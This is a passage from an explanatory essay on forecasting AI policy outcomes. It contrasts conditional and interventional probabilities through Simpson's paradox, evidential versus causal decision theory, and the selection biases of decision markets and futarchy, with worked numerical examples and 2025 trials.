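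If the companies also react to the forecast for the branch with the law, the correct forecast for that branch is 20.5%. If the law's chance of passing is still 70%, the overall risk after publication is about 24.8%, which is 7.7 points lower than before. The greater chance of adoption accounts for 6.25 of those points, and the companies' precautions account for about 1.4. A predictor asked about each branch separately does not have to work out the effect of publication on adoption, but still has to work out its effect on the companies' precautions.

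A forecast conditional on a law passing does not give the probability that it will pass. Anyone who needs that probability, such as an insurer, still needs an unconditional forecast. If legislators want to be on the winning side, the forecast can influence their votes, so 10% and 80% may again both be correct.

A forecast's influence on adoption can also do harm. If the predictor mistakenly estimated the risk with the law at 40%, the law would look worse than doing nothing. If its chance of passing then fell from 20% to 5%, the overall risk would rise from 32.5% to 34.4%. A predictor may also cause this kind of harm deliberately, by misreporting the risk in one branch to influence which branch the legislature chooses.

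### A test for policy questions

The formal condition can be tested by assuming the policy is in force exactly as the question describes it, then checking whether the risk would be the same after two very different published answers, such as 5% and 50%. If companies react as described above, the risk would be 22% after the first and 17.5% after the second, so the forecast still affects the risk even with the policy fixed. This 4.5-point gap is substantial, given that the law itself lowers the risk by 12.5 points. Comparing these results with the risk when no answer is published would also show any reaction to publication itself.

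To find ways the forecast could still influence the risk, one can consider each group likely to read it: those who will write the details of the policy, those who will enforce it, the companies it covers, and rivals at home and abroad. Would any of them act differently after reading 50% than after reading 5%, in a way that changes the risk? If so, the question should specify that action, unless its wording already does or the effect is too small to matter.

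"How likely is a serious AI incident by 2029 if Congress regulates frontier AI?" fails the test because "regulates" could mean anything from voluntary audits to a ban. Kokotajlo's suggestion of a 10% cap on the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research is a better starting point. If the question also specified a start date and a method of enforcement, legislators would have few details left to change. But AI companies not covered by the cap could still read the answer and speed up or slow down. A question about something closer to the policy, such as how much computing power the two companies would use for research under the cap, would pass more easily. Its answer would depend much less on who read it, but a senator would learn little from it about the risk of a serious incident.

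## Whether "if the policy is adopted" describes evidence or an intervention

The calculations so far have assumed that legislators have no evidence about the danger, so a predictor could learn nothing about the danger from the passage of the licensing law. Real legislators hold hearings, receive briefings and read about near misses. Suppose the legislature has an 80% chance of passing the law when danger is high and a 20% chance when it is low. As before, the law cuts the risk of a serious incident from 60% to 40% when danger is high and from 10% to 5% when it is low.

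### A good law that looks harmful

Imagine 1,000 possible futures, with high danger in 500 of them and low danger in the other 500. They divide as follows.

| | Danger high | Danger low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the law | 400 futures, 160 incidents | 100 futures, 5 incidents | 500 futures, 165 incidents (33%) |
| Without the law | 100 futures, 60 incidents | 400 futures, 40 incidents | 500 futures, 100 incidents (20%) |

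The conditional forecasts are therefore P(H | L) = 33% and P(H | no L) = 20%. The law makes incidents less likely at either level of danger, and imposing it from outside would lower the risk from 35% to 22.5%, even though the conditional forecast is 13 percentage points higher with the law than without it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The interventional forecasts of 22.5% and 35% give high and low danger equal weight. The conditional forecasts combine the same risks with different weights, because danger is high in 400 of the 500 futures in which the law passes but in only 100 of the 500 in which it fails:

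P(H | L) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

P(H | no L) = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

Neither pair of forecasts is wrong. A foreign insurer who knows nothing about the danger except that the law has passed should put the risk at 33%. But it is a mistake to read the 13-point gap as the effect of the law.

Suppose the law did nothing. The risk in the futures with the law would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, against 20% in the futures without it. Even a useless law would therefore appear to add 30 points, because legislatures are more likely to pass it when the risk is already high. The real law takes 17 points off the 50%, which is a large effect, but the remaining 33% is still above 20%.

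The law can look harmful even if the legislature is only moderately good at judging danger. If the legislature passes it with probability a when danger is high and 1 − a when danger is low, the law looks harmful once a exceeds about 65%.

Publishing accurate conditional forecasts can also make them false, because it can change the behaviour they were based on. Suppose legislators read the 33% and 20% as the risks that would result from passing the law and from rejecting it, so they set aside their own evidence and always reject the law. Rejection then no longer indicates low danger, and the risk without the law is 35%, not the published 20%.

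*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the choice has no effect on the outcome. Before the 2016 American election, voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush makes a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world. In four of them Kim Jong-un stays in power, and each candidate wins two of those four, with an attack following one of the two wins. In the other three a rebel overthrows Kim, no attack occurs, and Bush wins twice and Clinton once. An attack therefore follows one of Clinton's three wins and one of Bush's four, so the conditional probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4, and Bush looks safer. But the example stipulates that changing the winner would not change whether an attack occurs in any state, so the interventional probability is 2/7 for both.

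Although everyone in the story knows all of this, the discrepancy arises because the question asks about the states in which a candidate wins, not about the effect of the win. As a general check, Anders_H recommends assuming that the policy has no effect and seeing whether the proposed estimate comes out at zero.

### When the two readings agree

The two readings agree if the legislature decides by tossing a coin, and they also agree once the predictor conditions on danger. Among the 500 futures with high danger, the risk is 40% with the law and 60% without it, and these are also the risks if someone sets the law from outside. The same is true of the 5% and 10% when danger is low. Within each group, the passage of the law provides no further evidence about danger, because the level of danger is already given. Averaging with the original odds then recovers the interventional forecast:

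P(H | do(L)) = P(H | L, high) × P(high) + P(H | L, low) × P(low) = 22.5%

Anders_H makes the same adjustment for the election. The chance of an attack is 1/2 if Kim stays in power, whoever wins, and zero if he falls. Kim stays in power with probability 4/7, so the adjusted chance of an attack is 2/7 for both candidates.

Nobody can observe the danger directly, but the predictor doesn't need to. It is enough to condition on whatever evidence of danger moved the legislature. Suppose legislators rely on a safety report, which is alarming 90% of the time when danger is high and 10% of the time when it is low. They pass the law with a probability of 87.5% after an alarming report and 12.5% after a reassuring one. Overall, this gives the same 80% and 20% as before. A predictor who has seen the report would make these forecasts:

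| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarming report | 36.5% | 55% |
| After a reassuring report | 8.5% | 15% |

The law now looks beneficial in both rows, and the averages of the two columns are again 22.5% and 35%. The predictor still doesn't know how dangerous the technology is, but she knows as much about it as the legislators do, so she learns nothing new from their decision. Robin Hanson, the inventor of futarchy, makes a similar point about market prices in *Decision Selection Bias*. He says that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the people who decide use information that the prices do not include.

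The predictor must condition only on evidence from before the decision. If she also conditioned on how carefully companies behaved after the law passed, her estimate would leave out any effect the law had by changing that behaviour.

Anders_H doubts that anyone could do this for real policies. With ten yes-or-no confounders, a predictor would need forecasts for 1,024 combinations in each branch. Experts may also disagree about what the confounders are, or change their minds while the question is still open. The number of forecasts need not grow so fast if the causal diagram has few enough arrows, as one commenter on the post replied, but someone would still have to draw the diagram.

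### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities a rational person should act on. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the option that would be the best news, so she compares P(H | L) with P(H | no L). Under causal decision theory, she should choose the option with the best effects, so she compares P(H | do(L)) with P(H | do(no L)). Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* teach that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. Danger is causally independent of the law, since passing a law doesn't change how hazardous the models already were, but it is not evidentially independent, since the law's passage is a sign of danger.

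The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The player's expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that he takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that he takes both. An evidentialist therefore takes one box. A causalist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

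*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) says that Caspar Oesterheld used this problem in 2017 to argue that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. His reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. If traders bet on the player's winnings, and their bets count only if he makes a certain choice, they will value one-boxing at about $990,000 and two-boxing at about $11,000. A player who follows these prices takes one box, even if every trader believes in causal decision theory, because a trader's profit depends on what happens when the player makes that choice, not on what the choice causes. In the licensing example, the corresponding figures are 33% and 20%, and a legislature that followed them would reject a good law.

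Evidentialists ask causalists "why ain'cha rich?", since players who take one box end up rich. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this success doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory, because it doesn't generalise to other problems. Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument to advising people to fly First Class because First Class passengers are richer than those in Economy. He also describes a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Evidentialists and causalists both take two boxes in this version, while followers of functional decision theory take one and generally find a million dollars in it, so if wealth decided which theory was right, evidentialists would have to abandon their own.

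Causalists also object that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, a charge David Lewis made in 1981. A legislature that votes the law down because of the 33% gives itself good news about the danger without reducing it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that the theory has this flaw but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, because several other theories also recommend taking one box.

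Causal decision theory has difficulties too. Arif Ahmed presents cases about people who have strong evidence that the laws of nature are deterministic, and Schwarz calls these a powerful challenge to the theory. Ahmed also examines supposedly realistic Newcomb problems in which following evidential decision theory is obviously a mistake, and rejects most of them. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory and Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory, and concludes that neither theory is right as it stands.

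Some of this is relevant to policy. In a comment that Econlib reprints, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that financial markets can predict a central bank so well that a rate rise today may produce a reaction several years earlier. A causalist would deny that today's decision causes the earlier reaction, but would agree that the decision is evidence of what traders expected.

Newcomb-like choices also arise between governments. Suppose two countries are considering the same licensing law. Their legislatures have similar members, read the same reports and vote on the same day without knowing each other's result. Each country's law lowers the worldwide risk by 12.5 percentage points, from 35% with no law to 22.5% with one and 10% with both. The law is costly, and legislators think it is worth passing only if it lowers the risk by at least 15 points. Legislators in each country expect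 from experience that the other legislature will reach the same decision as their own 90% of the time.

A causalist calculates that the law lowers the risk by 12.5 points whatever the other country does, which is too small a reduction for her to vote yes. An evidentialist calculates that the risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 22.5% = 11.25% if her legislature passes the law and 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 22.5% = 33.75% if it does not. She votes yes because the difference is 22.5 points. If both legislatures consist of evidentialists, both will probably pass the law and be better off for it. If the second country voted a month later and copied the first, the causalist and the evidentialist would agree, because the first vote would then cause the second and do(L) would include that effect.

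A legislator may be unsure which theory is correct. In this example, the law has a net benefit of 7.5 points according to evidential decision theory and a net loss of 2.5 points according to causal decision theory. If she weighs these figures by her confidence in each theory, she should vote for the law if she gives the evidential theory a probability above 25%. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend a general argument of this kind for altruistic agents. Each further country that reasons the same way raises the stakes under the evidential theory but not under the causal one. The argument assumes that a point of risk counts equally under both theories, which a convinced causalist has little reason to accept.

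### What decision makers know about their own reasons

An evidentialist does not have to reject the licensing law. The 33% and 20% are the probabilities for an outsider who knows nothing about the danger. A legislator who has read the safety report should also condition on what it says. If the report was alarming, she compares 36.5% with 55% and votes for the law, as a causalist would.

Philosophers call the general version of this argument the tickle defence. The name comes from an example in which a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. A person who notices the craving, the "tickle", already has evidence that she has the gene, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued in the early 1980s that the defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models of how people deliberate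 and concludes that examining one's own beliefs and desires does break the correlation between the act and the state of the world, provided the deliberative process is suitable. He describes his proposal as modest.

The defence is persuasive for ordinary policy choices. It suggests that the dispute between the two theories matters less than the difference between what the predictor and the decision maker know. A published forecast comes from someone other than the decision maker, often long before the vote. Commenters on Anders_H's post objected that voters would already know by election day whether Kim had fallen. Anders_H replied that the problem arises for earlier forecasts, when the forecaster expects some later event to affect both the decision and the outcome. A legislator with new information can update her own beliefs, but she cannot get the right answer from a published 33% unless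 the predictor also says how it depends on that information.

A legislature also has hundreds of members, and no single member knows all the reasons for its decision. Suppose the safety report is alarming, which makes high danger 90% likely, but some members have also received a classified briefing. The briefing makes the law 95% likely to pass if danger is high and 50% likely if it is low. A predictor who has seen only the report would put the risk at 38.1% with the law and 33.7% without it, so the law looks harmful again, although enacting it would still reduce the risk from 55% to 36.5%. Conditioning on most of the legislature's reasons may therefore not be enough. An evidentialist member who has not seen the briefing faces the same problem if she treats her colleagues' decision as evidence.

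Problems also arise if the reasons for a decision fully determine it. If legislators passed the law after every alarming report and never after a reassuring one, no future would have an alarming report but no law. P(H | no L, alarming) would then be undefined, and past cases of the same kind could not be used to estimate it. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld 2018) proves the claim in its title, which shows how easily a decision maker can fall back on the raw correlation. In the licensing example, a government that kept no record of its reasons and repeated whatever had been followed by the fewest incidents would stop passing licensing laws.

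The two legislatures that vote on the same day are a harder case for the defence. Each may know every report and argument that the other has and still not know how either will vote until it has finished deliberating, so its own decision remains evidence about the other's. An evidentialist can accept this because she regards the correlation as a good reason to pass the law, rather than as spurious. More information won't settle the disagreement, so a predictor has to know which theory the decision maker accepts or provide both numbers.

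### What an intervention holds fixed

A causalist's question can be vague even if it names the exact text of the law, because the law's effects can depend on how it passes. If it passed after a disaster, the public would support it and the regulator would probably have money and staff. If it passed through a treaty, rival countries would have to follow similar rules. If it passed by a single vote in a divided legislature, companies might do as little as possible to comply because they expected the next legislature to repeal it.

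Suppose the risk of a serious incident, averaged over both levels of danger, is 17.5% if the law has the kind of support that follows a disaster, 12.5% if it comes with a treaty and 27.5% if it passes narrowly. Weights of 20%, 20% and 60% give the same 22.5% average as before. But do(L) does not specify the weights, and other weights give anything from 12.5% to 27.5%.

The conditional question does not have this gap. P(H | L) weighs each route by its probability among the futures in which the law passes, and the predictor can estimate those probabilities. But P(H | L) also includes what each route reveals about the danger. A disaster both creates support for a law and shows that the technology is dangerous. An interventional forecast may count the support as part of what makes the law work, but it should not raise the odds of high danger merely because the law has passed. If there has been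 no disaster, do(L) describes a law without that support, and the 17.5% figure does not apply.

Kment proposes evaluating any option by considering possible worlds in which the person takes it and every fact that the decision does not causally affect is the same as in the actual world. For the licensing law, the facts held fixed include how hazardous existing models are and what other governments have already decided. How companies comply, how much money the regulator later receives and whether a rival country responds can all change, because they come after the decision and may depend on it.

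Even this rule has to start from a particular decision. If the decision is the final vote, the bill's supporters and opponents are already fixed. If it is a party leader's choice a year earlier to back the bill, she might still win over opponents or start negotiations on a treaty. If it is a president's decision to sign, the legislature has already voted. All three decisions could lead to the same law but with different risks, and each person making one needs an answer about her own choice.

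The dates in the conditional question also affect its answer. The question "How likely is a serious incident by 2029 if the legislature passes the law by 2029?" includes incidents that happen before the law passes. If the legislature would pass the law only after an incident, the correct answer is 100%, however well the law works.

### Wording the question

For a reader who wants to know what the law's passage reveals, such as the foreign insurer, a conditional question could read:

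> Suppose you learn that the legislature passed this bill by the end of 2027, for whatever reason, and you learn nothing else. How likely is a serious AI incident between the bill's passage and 2029?

With the original numbers, the answer is 33% if the bill passes and 20% if it fails. The words "for whatever reason" mean that the predictor should include everything that adoption suggests about the danger.

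A legislator who wants to know what the law would do needs a different question:

> The legislature will vote on this bill on 1 March 2027. How likely is a serious AI incident between the vote and 2029 if the bill passes by one vote, and how likely if it fails by one vote? Everything before the vote is the same in both cases, including how dangerous AI models are and what other governments have decided, so your odds of high danger should be the same for both answers. After the vote, everyone responds to the result as they actually would.

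If a narrow vote has the weak effect described above, the answers are 27.5% and 35%. The bill still helps, but by 7.5 points instead of 12.5. Specifying the margin lowers the apparent benefit because it rules out the treaty and the public support that would have made the law more effective.

If the safety report is already out, the question should specify that the predictor has read it. After an alarming report, both answers will be higher, and the law's benefit may be too, since the law prevents more incidents when danger is high. A legislator who has also seen a classified briefing can ask for separate answers for high and low danger and weight them by how likely she thinks each is, without revealing the briefing's contents.

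## Whether decision markets and futarchy recover the effect of a policy

A legislator can ask a single predictor for either a conditional or an interventional forecast, but traders in a betting market answer the question that determines their profits, even if the organiser meant to ask a different one. This matters for decision markets, which are sets of prediction markets, one for each option. The organiser cancels all bets on the options that the decision maker does not choose. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates the proposal to a post of 25 April 1996, which combined the older ideas that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular decision. He calls the system futarchy when governments use it, with voters defining the measure of success.

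### From bets to a decision

For the licensing law, the organiser would issue two contracts, each of which pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens by 2029. The first counts only if the law passes, and the second only if it fails. If the law fails, trades in the first contract are refunded. At a set time the organiser compares the two prices, and the option with the lower price wins because the aim is to avoid incidents. Under futarchy this result is binding, while in an advisory market legislators can ignore it.

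In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson describes a version without refunds. A bank splits a dollar into two notes, one that pays $1 if the law passes and another that pays $1 if it fails. Traders also buy a note that pays $1 if the law passes and an incident follows. If the "law" note costs 50 cents and the "law and incident" note costs 16.5 cents, the implied risk of an incident if the law passes is 16.5/50, or 33%.

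In both versions, a trader who buys the first contract at price q expects a profit of

P(L) × (P(H | L) − q)

which is zero when q equals the conditional probability P(H | L). Take the legislature that tends to pass the law when danger is high, so that the conditional risks are 33% with the law and 20% without it. Suppose the contract for the law starts at 22.5 cents, the risk if someone imposed the law from outside. The law has a 50% chance of passing, so a buyer expects to gain 0.5 × (33 − 22.5) = 5.25 cents per contract. Traders who know perfectly well that the law reduces risk will still buy until the price reaches 33 cents, and anyone who tries to push it back down to 22.5 will lose money on average.

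Hanson accepts that this can happen. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he attributes decision selection bias to new information that may appear after traders set the prices and then influence the decision.

Hanson's own example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company board deciding whether to dump its chief executive. In a simplified version, the stock would be worth $100 without him and is equally likely to be worth $80 or $115 with him. The average with him is $97.50, so based on what the traders know, the board should dump him. But the board knows which figure is right and will keep him only if it is $115, so the contract for keeping him trades at $115. The board chooses well here, and only an outsider who reads the prices as the effects of keeping or dumping him would be mistaken. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and considers the problem rare overall.

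### Dynomight's coins

Letting the prices make the decision prevents a board or legislature from acting on private information. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in 2025 that this does not solve the problem, because the traders themselves may learn something before the market closes.

Suppose traders can bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this side is heads, so coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

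Now suppose the organiser reveals the truth about coin B a day before the close. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to about $1 and the organiser will flip it. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and early buyers will get their money back. A contract on B therefore almost never loses. Hanson's analysis allows for a "deviant choice rate" α, the probability that the market picks the wrong coin even after the revelation. The early price of B is the chance of heads given that the organiser flips B:

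0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

With α at 5%, this is 0.5605/0.581, or about 96 cents. It falls to 59 cents only if α is 50%, when the choice no longer depends on what traders have learned.

The early price is a very poor guide to flipping B today, but nobody acts on it. By the close, everyone knows what B is, and the organiser flips the right coin. Dynomight therefore devised a version in which the distortion lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the truth about B, and any other number changes nothing. The market is as likely to close before the truth is revealed as after.

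If closure comes first and B has the higher price, the organiser flips B, which has a 59% chance of landing heads. If revelation comes first, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. So the organiser flips B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that B is flipped and lands heads is 0.59. Its price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. Since the odds are the same every morning, the price stays there until one of the two events occurs, and if closure comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

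Traders can't fix this by expecting A to have the higher price. If they did, they would expect the organiser to flip B only after learning that it always lands heads, so B would be worth a dollar and would have the higher price. Choosing B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but B would also be priced above a coin that landed heads 74% of the time, and choosing it would then lower the chance by 15 points.

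### The licensing law as a trick coin

The same thing can happen to a policy. Suppose the legislature has bound itself to follow the market. The law is costly, so it passes only if its contract trades at least 10 cents below the contract for no law. The safety report from the earlier example is due soon, and the vote is equally likely to come before or after it. The report has a 50% chance of being alarming, in which case the risk is 36.5% with the law and 55% without it, so the law passes. If the report is reassuring, the risks are 8.5% and 15%, and the law fails because it lowers the risk by only 6.5 points.

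If the vote comes before the report, the law should pass, since it would lower the risk from 35% to 22.5%. But suppose traders expect an early vote to reject it. The law then passes only after an alarming report, so the contract conditional on passage trades at 36.5 cents. The contract conditional on rejection trades at about 28.3 cents, because it covers both early votes, with a risk of 35%, and votes after a reassuring report, with a risk of 15%. The law therefore appears to raise the risk by about 8 points, and an early vote rejects it, as traders expected.

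If traders instead expected an early vote to pass the law, the prices would be about 27.2 cents with the law and 15 cents without it, so the vote would again reject it. Rejection is the only result consistent with the prices, even though every trader is rational and no legislator has private information.

### Bolton Bailey's test

Bolton Bailey turned the first coin example into a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. He kept the odds of 60% and 59%, and promised to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close and to flip whichever coin then had the higher price. The site's newsletter, in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reports that coin B soon reached 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

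A price of 90 cents corresponds to a deviant choice rate of about 14% under the formula above. Traders seem to have understood the incentive and allowed for some chance that the market would pick the wrong coin. This confirms that early prices can be far from the true odds. The test did not include random closure, so it does not show real traders choosing the worse option.

The newsletter compares the example to gerrymandering, a real abuse that nobody regards as a fatal flaw in republics. It considers the coins artificial because traders know the exact odds, the organiser reveals one coin's nature before the close, and the market alone makes the decision. The exact odds don't matter, since the derivation uses only what traders currently believe and the 59% could be a rough guess. The other two features do matter, but new information before a decision is normal in policy, where committees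 hold hearings to obtain it. And if a council made the final decision instead of the market, its private information could create the bias that Hanson described.

Manifold users also played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles, choosing the move with the highest price in a decision market each round. They won 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence that the prices were right.

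### An impossibility theorem

Dynomight proved that an organiser cannot solve the problem in general by replacing the $1 payout for heads with a different payout. In the theorem, a trader pays x for a contract, the market's final price is y, and the outcome is z. The payout can be any function of x, y and z, except that the trader must get exactly x back if y is below a fixed threshold.

Take two sets of beliefs that agree on how likely the price is to end below the threshold and on everything that would happen if it ended above. They disagree only about how the option would turn out in the cases where the price ends below it. Both give every contract the same expected payout, because in those cases the trader gets a refund whatever the outcome would have been. Traders with either set of beliefs therefore pay the same price, although they disagree about the option's average result. (Dynomight's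 first version required only equal average outcomes above the threshold. A reader pointed out that payouts could still differ, and Dynomight strengthened the assumption.)

In the licensing example, suppose the law passes if the report is alarming and fails if it is reassuring. Two traders agree that the risk with the law is 36.5% after an alarming report. After a reassuring report, one thinks the law would leave a risk of 8.5% and the other 30%. Averaged over both reports, the first puts the risk with the law at 22.5% and the second at 33.25%, but both will pay 36.5 cents in the market for the "law" branch. The market for the "no law" branch doesn't help, because it pays according to what happens without the law.

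The theorem is about prices, but a decision maker may need only the ranking of the options. The theorem doesn't prove that futarchy usually picks the wrong option, which is why the version with random closure matters. It also assumes that a low price always cancels the bets. If the organiser sometimes carried out the option despite a low price, traders would have money at stake in those cases too, and the theorem would no longer apply.

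Some defenders of futarchy reply that the trader whose purchase would tip the decision has no reason to overpay. If a price of 50 cents triggers a coin's flip and she pushes the price from 49 to 51, she causes the flip herself, so she can't assume that a better-informed trader has checked the coin. That is correct if she knows that the market is about to close and that no news will arrive first, but she knows neither if the market closes at a random time. In that case, if she pushes coin B's price from 60 cents to 61, her contract is still worth 74 cents, because she may get a refund if B turns out to be the bad coin.

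### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that both coin examples produce badly biased prices and that basing decisions on a naive reading of those prices would be a mistake. He proposes several ways to avoid the sequence that causes the bias.

People who have the decision maker's information should be able to trade. If a legislator learns from a classified briefing that danger is high, she can buy both contracts until they reach 40 cents with the law and 60 cents without it. The gap between the prices then shows the law's effect at that level of danger. Publishing the information would move the prices in the same way.

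The decision maker should also announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders don't have to worry about later news. Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before that period starts, so that information that might otherwise emerge during the measurement comes out earlier.

However, the gap has to be almost completely closed. Suppose the chance that the safety report arrives between the measurement and the vote falls from 50% to 5%. The law still passes only if the report is alarming, so its contract stays at 36.5 cents. The contract without the law trades at about 34.5 cents, so the market still rejects a law that would cut the risk by 12.5 points. Even when nobody expects an option to win, its price depends on the circumstances in which it would win, however unlikely they are.

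Randomising some decisions addresses this. In one of Hanson's designs, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the coin selects the law and, separately, on what will happen if the coin rejects it. Because a coin decides, the prices match the interventional forecasts of 22.5% and 35%. The legislature uses these prices to decide in the other 35 cases out of 36.

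Hanson also suggests a version that randomly rejects only about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the licensing example, they would. The legislature accepts the law in 500 of 1,000 futures. Rejecting it at random in 25 of those 500 raises the average risk across all futures without the law from 20% to only 21.4%, far below the true 35%, because 500 of the 525 rejections are still ordinary ones.

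If the contracts covered only the 25 random rejections, the price would be 50 cents, 17 cents above the price for accepted laws that go ahead. That gap is a causal effect, but only for futures in which the legislature wants the law. An undecided legislature needs the overall figure of 12.5.

Hanson proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as an additional option, when a decision maker doesn't know when it will want to decide. With the two coins, A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59. If the organiser could wait until the truth about B came out, waiting would be worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6 cents. Under this proposal, the possibility of learning more raises the price of waiting instead of inflating the price of B.

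### Whether futarchy is parasitic

A critic who calls futarchy "parasitic" on the organisations it governs thinks Hanson's remedies fail even in principle, because when a market makes the decision, traders' beliefs about what adoption would signal can create a confounder.

The main example is a proposal to build a $500 million bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue is a waste of money, but if traders think a market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, contracts that pay out if it is built will be worth more. The market may also reject a useful bailout because approval would suggest that a crisis is coming.

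The model behind this has good and bad times, with welfare W(G) and W(B), and a policy that changes welfare by τ. Approval has probability a in good times and 1 − a in bad times. If the policy's effect is the same in both, the difference between the two contract prices is

[W(G) − W(B)] × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + τ

The last term is the effect of the policy, and everything before it is the signal. Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and building the statue lowers welfare by 5 points. Suppose also that the chance of approval is 70% in good times and 30% in bad times. The contract for approval is then worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80, and the one for rejection is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, so the statue appears to add 15 points.

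The model assumes the 70% and doesn't explain how it would arise in a market whose own prices determine the decision. Such a market can approve more often in good times only if traders' news about the economy moves its prices. If the prices reflect all that news by the close, the last trader learns nothing more from approval. With good and bad times still equally likely, approval is then worth 70 and rejection 75, so the market rejects the statue. The bias can affect the decision in this way only if some information remains outside the prices, as in Hanson's account.

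The critic's better argument is that a false belief about what rejection means can last because nobody loses money on it. Suppose every trader thinks the market would reject the statue only if someone had learned of a coming slump. The contract for rejection then trades at 50 and the contract for approval at 70, so the market approves the statue and everyone who traded the rejection contract gets a refund. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, an outcome that persists only because people expect it.

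A rich trader could end it by buying rejection contracts until their price passed 70. The market would then reject the statue, and the contracts, which cost her at most about 71, would be worth 75 on average. A trader with little money couldn't move the price far enough and would get a refund. So the danger depends on how much money informed traders have, and it is greatest in thin markets.

The critic also has doubts about randomisation. If the decision maker tosses a coin in 5% of cases but the contracts cover all cases, the statue's apparent benefit falls only from 15 points to 14. The prices would favour rejection only if the decision maker randomised more than 75% of the time. Hanson's dice avoid this problem because the contracts pay only after a random decision, so the prices estimate the causal effect however rare such decisions are. The critic replies that traders will account for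 how decision makers use the prices. But that use affects only decisions for which the bets are cancelled, so it doesn't change a contract's value.

The cost of correcting a wrong price is a more serious problem. Suppose the contract for the law under the dice scheme trades at 25 cents when the true risk is 22.5%. A trader who sells it must set aside 75 cents to cover a possible loss, but the contract takes effect only once in 72 times, when the dice show two ones and the coin selects the law. Her expected gain is therefore 0.035 cents. If her 75 cents could earn 4% a year in savings, waiting a month for the decision costs her 0.25 cents. She will leave the price alone unless it is wrong by more than about 18 cents. A company that wants a particular decision may find it worthwhile to distort the price, since it too will rarely have to pay.

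A commenter on the critic's essay suggested letting traders bet without setting money aside. The critic objected that people who might default have less reason to trade honestly. The commenter then proposed "lottery collateral", which a third party would sell as claims that pay out only if the random decision happens. The seller of the law contract could cover her 75 cents with claims that cost about one cent, and the lost interest would be far less than her expected gain. The proposal looks sound in theory, but it would make it cheaper to distort prices as well as to correct them.

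The critic cites Ford's internal markets of the mid-2000s, where employees bet on how much customers would like a car feature if the company tested it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts with low and intermediate prices were heavily overpriced. The critic suspects that employees treated a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned from Ford that some features in the data had never been shown to customers, and that the company may have unwound those bets instead of settling them at zero. This could explain the overpricing without any selection bias.

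### Trials in 2025

Blockchain projects have run most of the recent trials. In 2025, Optimism, which supports a network of linked blockchains, compared futarchy with its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, futarchy and the council each selected five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The goal was to increase "total value locked", the value of assets users deposit in applications on the network. Traders used play money to estimate how much each project's total value locked would increase over 84 days if it received a grant.

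The projects the market selected grew more, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. The analysis studies the effect of the grants as a separate question, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares projects just above and just below a cutoff.

That question is separate because the market estimated each project's growth with a grant, not how much the grant would add. Suppose one project would grow by $20 million with a grant and $19 million without one, while another would grow by $10 million with it and $2 million without. The first would get the grant, although the second would gain eight times as much from it. This would be a mistake even if every price were free of selection bias. A reader who replied to Optimism noted that the market had predicted an increase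 of about $239 million, against about $31 million realised, and suggested that changes in asset prices and exchange rates might explain much of the measured growth. The forecast was nearly eight times the realised increase, but the size of the error doesn't show whether selection bias caused it.

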